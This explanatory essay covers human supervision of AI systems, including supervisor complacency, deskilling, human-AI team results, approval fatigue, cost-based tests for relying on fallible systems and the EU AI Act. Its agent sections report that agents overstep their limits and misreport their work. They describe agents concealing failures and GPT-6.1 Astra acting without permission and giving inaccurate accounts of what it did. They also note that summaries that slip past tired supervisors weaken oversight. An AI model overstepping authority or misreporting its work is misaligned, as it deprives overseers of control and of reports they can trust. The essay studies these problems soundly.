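As a system becomes more accurate, its supervisors find fewer errors and have less reason to expect any. Suppose a caseworker spends two minutes checking each change an agent makes to claimants' bank details, and one change in 1,000 is wrong. She would have one error to find in about every 33 hours of checking. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.9% of the time, and she might not learn of her mistakes for weeks. Psychologists call the resulting lack of attention complacency.

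Complacency among supervisors can cancel out part of an improvement in the system. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and supervisors correct 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are still wrong after review. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time but supervisors become complacent and correct just 30% of its errors, 1.4% are still wrong. The new version makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 30%.

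Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to take over, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, if an office automates its routine claims, its caseworkers are left with the unusual and difficult ones. They learned what a normal file looks like by handling routine claims, and new recruits may never get that training.

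Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez gives the figures, which cover 19 experienced doctors.

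| | Before the AI system | After the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the patients' age and sex.

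This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors or patients to periods with and without exposure to AI, so something other than the AI system may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways that the data did not record, and detection may vary with the season or a centre's workload. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection in examinations without it. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last.

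However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI support. Doctors also find more adenomas while the AI system is running. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the detection rate was 54.8% with such a system and 40.4% without one. A clinic that always has the system available may therefore gain overall even if its doctors lose some skill, though that loss would make them worse at finding the growths that the system misses.

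### Are people and AI better together than either alone?

An AI system supervised by people can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the system would unsupervised. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone and the two did together.

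The experiments used many different scores, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

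The average combines opposite results. People and the AI system together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a group of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
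|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust their own answer or the system's. For example, people who struggle to tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling a system that can. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the requirement that a supervisor know better than the system.

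The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among fixed options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). Combinations did better on average when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were too few data to rule out chance. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

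Supervision may still be useful despite these results. More than 95% of the combinations used one way of dividing the work, in which a person saw the system's output on every case and usually made the final decision. Only three of the experiments gave people and the system separate parts of the task. An average score is also a poor measure of how well supervisors prevent rare disasters, which may be the main reason to have them. The standard is also demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether people or the system will do better.

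The first meta-analysis mostly covered systems older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They cover 420 papers and find much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and the system handled different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were also larger when the system gave an explanation, but perhaps only because explanations lead people to follow a system that is better than they are.

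AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The averages are also weak evidence about the newest systems, because they combine different generations of models and include only peer-reviewed work, which often appears long after the model it tested.

In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In Cohen and colleagues' small experiment with law-school questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model, did help people. Neither experiment tested people who supervise a 2026 model in their daily work.

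### A trial in which supervision worked

The strongest evidence that people can work well with an AI system comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which the system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the work involved.

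| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with far fewer readings. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise in this rate. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but the interval is too wide to show that AI support reduced it.

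The radiologists often overrode the system. It placed 3,800 scans in its high-risk group, more than three times the number of women they called back in total. It marked 655 of these scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was obviously false. According to Hernström and colleagues, they called back only 38.9% of them. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so most of the system's warnings were wrong, as were most of the benefits office's fraud flags. The radiologists dismissed most of the warnings, and interval cancers did not increase.

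Several features of the trial made this easier. The system's marks on the image were hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of a reading, so they could form their own view first. They could check a mark by looking at that part of the image. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year. The radiologists had the final say and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. They also learned from later tests whether the women they had called back had cancer, whereas a caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never find out.

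Radiologists also saw the system's risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues explain that this was meant to make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The score's influence could have led them to miss cancers on low-risk scans, as in the eye-tracking study, but the interval-cancer results show no sign that any such misses outweighed the benefits.

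The trial compared AI-supported radiologists with two radiologists, not with the system alone, so it can't show how many of the system's errors people corrected. It also didn't vary the features of the design to test which ones mattered. It used one company's software in one country, between 2021 and 2022, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Errors that no single case reveals

People who check one case at a time will miss some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could see that a particular alert was false, but someone had to count the patients who developed sepsis without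 an alert to learn that the system missed most cases.

A biased prediction target can be just as hard to notice. Sánchez describes a commercial system that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. US hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who reviewed the selected patients would have found that they needed care, but she would not have seen the patients the system had passed over.

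A benefits office therefore needs people to review flags and somebody to supervise the whole deployment. The supervisor can compare flag rates between neighbourhoods, investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, and follow what happens after appeals.

### Supervising agents

An agent is harder to supervise than a system that produces one score for each case. If an agent acts every two seconds, it takes 1,800 actions in an hour, and a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to judge each one would take ten hours to review them. She therefore has to skip most of the actions, rely on a summary, or make the agent wait.

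Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A clerk who has approved 80 harmless changes to claimants' addresses is likely to approve the next request, even if it changes a bank account. The requests also interrupt users' work, which gives users a reason to approve quickly.

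Supervisors who can't follow every step of an agent's work look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. The agent's report may not reveal the problem either, because agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by making up a file they could not find.

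Mitchell and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such findings: "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors who hand over the work practise it less, become less able to judge it and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they approve more than they should. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought, which would weaken supervision further.

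The paper draws this conclusion from existing research, much of it on activities related to supervising an agent, and does not test it experimentally. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but this is weak evidence of how many of an agent's errors they would catch. Budzyń and colleagues measured a practical skill, but in doctors who used AI as an aid, not in people who supervised an agent. The training loop is a prediction. A direct test would have people supervise an agent for several months and compare how many errors they caught at the beginning and end.

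Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it does not show that people can't improve with practice. To the objection that better training will make agents so reliable that they need little supervision, Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human approval cannot produce it if the people who approve are no longer paying attention.

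They propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The supervisor records her own decision before she sees the agent's, or answers a question about what her approval assumes |
| Decision design | The agent takes minor actions without asking, groups related actions for review, and leaves routine checks to software |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, and plants known errors |
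| Training and exercises | Supervisors regularly do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Supervisors take breaks, change tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Supervisors know the work, gain nothing from approving an output and have no targets that reward speed |

Parts of this list have some support from other settings. MASAI's radiologists looked at each scan before seeing the system's marks, and in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who first made their own estimates were better at correcting the model. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support dividing the work. The evidence for training is weaker, since the physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice. No one has tested the full set of remedies on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike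 systems that make them think harder, and that an employer could use data on reviewers' attention to watch and punish them.

Planting known errors is especially useful because it measures whether supervision works. A high approval rate doesn't, because it may mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is looking. Suppose the benefits office secretly adds 50 wrong flags to the caseworkers' files over a few months, and the caseworkers reverse 30 of them. The office can estimate that they catch 60% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The planted flags have to resemble real mistakes, and the office must make sure that none of them leads to a stopped payment. It also has to plant flags that it knows to be right, because a caseworker who reversed every flag would catch all the wrong ones.

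## When is it justified to rely on a system that errs?

The benefits office can use planted errors and random checks to find out how often its decisions are wrong, but it needs another way to decide what error rate is acceptable. The most common way is to estimate the total harm and expense the errors would cause and compare that with the harm and expense of the alternatives.

### The expected-cost test

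The office estimates how many errors of each kind each option will produce. It multiplies each number by the cost of one such error, then adds up the results and the cost of any checking. Relying on the system passes the test if no other option has a lower total. The options have to include not using the system, since an office that compares only ways of using it can't find out whether they are all worse than not using it.

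Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to each wrong accusation, 5 to each missed fraud and 0.2 to each caseworker's review. Only the ratios affect the comparison. A wrong accusation has a larger loss than a missed fraud because an honest person may be unable to pay her rent. As before, 100 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 95 of them along with 495 honest claims. Caseworkers reverse 60% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 19 frauds.

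| Option | Wrong accusations | Missed frauds | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Act on every flag | 495 | 5 | 0 | 4,975 |
| Review every flag | 198 | 24 | 590 | 2,218 |

Review cuts the cost of acting on the flags by more than half, but the office would still do far better to pay every claim without screening. Investigating all 10,000 claims by hand would not solve the problem either, because the reviews alone would cost 2,000.

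Paying everyone costs 500. The reviewed system costs 118 for reviews and 120 for missed frauds, so it does better only if wrong accusations cost less than the remaining 262. That allows about 26 wrong accusations, so caseworkers would have to reverse about 95% of the 495 wrong flags. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment fell far short of that rate.

The verdict depends heavily on the numbers. Each row of the next table changes one feature of the example and leaves the rest alone.

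| Change | Pay every claim | Act on every flag | Review every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4,975 | 2,218 |
| A wrong accusation costs 1 instead of 10 | 500 | 520 | 436 |
| A missed fraud costs 50 instead of 5 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 3,298 |
| 10% of claims are fraudulent instead of 1% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 3,280 |
| Caseworkers reverse 98% of wrong flags but also clear 40% of right ones | 500 | 4,975 | 432 |

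Reviewing every flag costs the least in all four changed rows. A wrong accusation might cost 1 if the office only delayed the payment for a few days and then restored it automatically. Making an action reversible can therefore justify a system that would otherwise fail the test. A missed fraud might cost 50 if the office paid large one-off grants that it could never recover.

The last row describes caseworkers who accuse someone only if they find documentary evidence. They miss twice as many of the flagged frauds but accuse only about 10 honest people instead of 198. Even if finding the documents took longer, the office would be better off as long as a review cost less than about 0.3.

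### How much evidence is enough?

The stricter caseworkers do better because they demand stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, and the costs determine how strong it should be. If a claimant is fraudulent with probability p, accusing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 10, and letting her claim pass has an expected cost of p × 5. Accusing her is cheaper only if p is above two-thirds. In general, if a is the cost of a wrong accusation and m the cost of a missed fraud, the office should accuse only if

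p > a/(a + m)

Only 16% of flagged claimants are fraudulent, and only 28% of those still accused after the ordinary review. Both shares are well below the required standard. With the stricter review, about 85% of those accused are fraudulent.

Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his 1953 article "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects.

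Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people act on it. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, and the scientist who tests it can't choose one standard that suits both. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has to accept that 95% is the right figure, and that this too could be a mistake with consequences.

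Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the years, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

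Developers of prediction systems face the same choice when they label training data. Suppose some past claimants were overpaid and their files don't show whether they lied. If the developer labels these cases as fraud, the system will flag more people who made honest mistakes. The office can later raise the score at which it flags a claim, but it can't correct for a decision it doesn't know about. An office that buys a system should therefore ask how accurate it is and how the developer treated doubtful cases.

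### Comparing machines with people

People who defend the use of fallible systems often point out that human decision-makers make mistakes too. The expected-cost test supports this argument because it compares a system with the available alternatives, none of which is perfect.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, Grove and colleagues found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. These methods were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to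 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which suggests that a personal impression can distract from better evidence.

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes every week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. This supports letting caseworkers overrule a system when they have a decisive fact that it lacks, but not whenever a case feels unusual, because in most cases that feel unusual they have no such fact.

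"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial with those of an algorithm, using data on several hundred thousand people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, and the researchers trained the algorithm to predict that risk. In their simulations, using the algorithm's decisions instead of the judges' reduced the number of defendants who failed to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

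This result has a serious problem. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons missing from the data, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. If so, the algorithm would underestimate the danger of releasing them.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so the two groups of 100 should be similar. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest for jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. They know what all of these people did because the judges released them all. The algorithm chose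 whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

That method works only for jailing more people. The headline figures also depend on the algorithm releasing defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate these defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. They report that substantial gains remain under more pessimistic assumptions. The study is strong evidence that judges rank defendants poorly, but weaker evidence about how many jailed defendants a court could safely release. No court tested the algorithm, and judges might have ignored its advice.

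A system must also be compared with what people would do without it. If caseworkers already screened every claim, the system's greater accuracy at finding fraud would be a good argument for using it. But in the example, the benefits office's best alternative is to pay claims without screening them, and the system does worse than that no matter how inaccurate caseworkers would be.

### Errors that add up differently

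The expected-cost test treats two wrong decisions as equally bad whether they affect one person or two. This is a problem when many institutions use the same system. Suppose 1,000 suitable applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrong rejections. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers all use the same screening system with the same settings, it rejects the same 100 people every time, and those people get no offers.

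Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that the main thing wrong with arbitrary algorithmic decisions is that they can shut the same person out everywhere. One employer's strange rule does an applicant little harm if she can apply elsewhere, but she has nowhere to go if every employer uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) that employers can also make worse hires overall when they share one algorithm than when they judge separately, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them alone.

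Human recruiters don't err independently either, and many have shared the same prejudices, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. The test can also account for the problem if someone counts the people who get no offers instead of counting rejections. But an individual employer has little reason to do this and usually doesn't know what software the others use, so a regulator or the company that sells the system would have to do it.

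### Who pays for the errors?

An organisation may leave out costs that fall on other people. Suppose the benefits office counts only its own expenses, and a wrong accusation costs it 0.5 in staff time for handling the appeal. Acting on every flag then appears to cost about 273, reviewing the flags 337, and paying every claim 500. Acting on every flag now looks like the best option, although it was by far the worst when the costs to claimants were included, and those costs have not changed.

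Part of the objection remains even when every cost is counted properly. If each wrong accusation is assigned a cost of 1, reviewing the flags costs 436 in total, less than the 500 for paying everyone. But 198 honest claimants still have their payments delayed to save taxpayers money. Unlike a patient who accepts the risk of a fallible scan for her own benefit, these claimants did not agree to the risk and get nothing in return.

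Some people reply that every public institution imposes such risks, including courts, which sometimes convict innocent people. The office could also compensate the people it wrongly delays. The total of 436 already includes their losses, so the office could repay them in full and still save money. If an office says that it can't afford compensation, that is evidence that its system fails the test once all the costs are included. However, compensation reaches only the people the office later recognises as honest, and money does not make up for every kind of harm.

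### When nobody knows the probability

The test requires a probability for each kind of error, and rare disasters often have no good estimate. Suppose an agent saves the office 500 a year but might one day corrupt all its records, at a cost of a million. The agent is worth having only if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 2,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 6,000 years without a disaster.

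When a system's probability of error is uncertain, one response is to assume the highest probability the evidence allows. This guards against wishful thinking, but applied strictly it would rule out almost any new system. Rejecting a system can also be dangerous. A hospital that rejects a cancer-screening system because of an unknown risk may be accepting a known number of missed cancers.

Reducing the harm is often easier than estimating its probability. If the office keeps a separate backup that the agent can't reach, and restoring the records costs 1,000, the agent is worth using unless it corrupts them more often than once every two years. The office can detect a problem that frequent within a few years. Some harms, above all deaths, can't be undone, and for those the uncertainty remains.

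### Decisions based on people's futures

In "Against Predictive Optimization" (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that a whole class of systems fails the test, even on the criteria its developers choose. These systems use machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Examples include the bail algorithm and systems that predict whether a student will drop out or a child will suffer abuse. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems as case studies, and found that the same seven objections applied to all eight.

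- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, because the decision itself can change the outcome.
- Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will be used on.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, as the Fragile Families Challenge suggests.
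- Technical adjustments can't fix differences in how well the system works for different groups.
- A proper way to contest decisions costs so much that it cancels out the savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, instead of critics having to show that it is.

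Most of these objections are reasons to think that developers use overly favourable numbers in the expected-cost test, not reasons to reject the test, and a good trial could answer some of them. The four-variable regression in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted poorly, but a poor prediction may still be better than the judgement of an official who has to decide anyway. Meehl's supporters would say that officials also make predictions, but less accurately and without making their method explicit.

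The paper's most useful contribution may be to widen the list of options beyond judges and algorithms. In New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) redesigned the court summons form for minor offences so that the date was easier to find, and failures to appear fell by 13%. In a separate experiment, text-message reminders reduced them by 21%. Neither measure requires predictions about individuals or causes anyone to be jailed by mistake.

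This argument largely does not apply to the benefits office's system. That system tries to detect fraud that has already happened, so there is a fact for a caseworker to find.

### Autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, citing unreliability as a reason. The US Department of Defense defines these as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such weapons.

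The dispute was over contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Claude was already in use for intelligence analysis and planning. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and he later gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because of its threat to liberty, rather than the risk of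 error.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises Anthropic's position that Claude could not yet carry out this kind of warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake might be. This is an argument from inductive risk. The same error rate could be acceptable in a system that sorts intelligence reports for an analyst.

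The government's main reply was about who should decide. At a meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The department also denied wanting to use the models in the way Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying it did not want AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service notes that this does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can meet the requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

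The government also argued that the restrictions made the system unreliable. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the military would have to use a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or be disabled during an operation. Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

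The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled it unlawful under one statute and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The judge noted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that the majority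 dismissed the lack of a kill switch because Anthropic still shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

The rulings were about procurement law, free speech and due process, so they did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough. Amodei's statement gives no error rate for Claude and no threshold for an acceptable one. It also doesn't compare Claude with the soldiers or older targeting systems that would otherwise do the job. The government offered no evidence that Claude could select targets reliably, and said it did not intend to let Claude select them.

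Even without those figures, there are several reasons for caution. A wrong strike is irreversible, the civilians it kills did not accept the risk, and a model that misidentifies a vehicle may make the same mistake in every weapon that carries it. An enemy will also try to deceive the system, so its performance in tests is a weak guide to its performance in battle. The strongest argument for relying on the system is that a slower, human-controlled weapon may fail to stop an attack that kills people.

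The question of who decides resembles the disagreement between Rudner and Jeffrey. On Jeffrey's view, Anthropic should report how reliable Claude is and let an elected government decide how much error to accept. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. But a government can accept a risk on the public's behalf without being entitled to a particular company's help in taking it. Amodei accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

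### An agent that exceeded its authority

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra applied to every use of the model. The company had planned to launch it in October for complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

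According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was worse in some ways but had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", in which an agent gives up too early. Jain described a trade-off, since an agent trained to push past obstacles may also push past limits that its user set.

An average success rate would hide this trade-off. Suppose an old model gives up on 100 tasks in 1,000 and exceeds its authority on one, while a new model gives up on 50 and exceeds its authority on five. The new model fails 55 times instead of 101, but it does more harm overall if exceeding authority is more than 12.5 times as harmful as giving up. It could easily be that harmful if it means deleting a customer's files or entering another company's systems. Inaccurate reports also make checking more work, because a user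 who can't rely on the agent's summary has to go through the record of its actions.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own, but its decision makes sense by this test. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the improvement while they waited, and OpenAI could use the time to look for the cause.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether it acts as people intend). However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a problem similar to one that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

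Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a modest standard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A company that always compares a new model with the last one can let its standards slip a little with each release. To prevent this, it could set a limit in advance on how often a model may exceed its authority or misreport its work, and publish that limit with the test results. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

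## What should rules on human supervision require?

A company can relax a limit that it has set on a model's failures, so legislators have begun to put requirements into law. Many of these laws rely on human supervision and describe what supervisors must be able to do, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The benefits office's fraud system would probably be high-risk, because the annex covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits.

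The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and the supervision it needs. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no number. A vendor could declare 95% accuracy for the fraud system, and the office would still have to work out for itself that about five in six flags were wrong.

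Article 14 deals with human supervision. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that its supervisors can do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
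- stop the system in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed a language model's bad advice. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for supervisors to review each case or requires anyone to test how many errors they catch.

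A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would miss 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 16%. But they look at the same two faces, and a close lookalike may fool them both, so the true figure is probably between 16% and 40%. If EU or national lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

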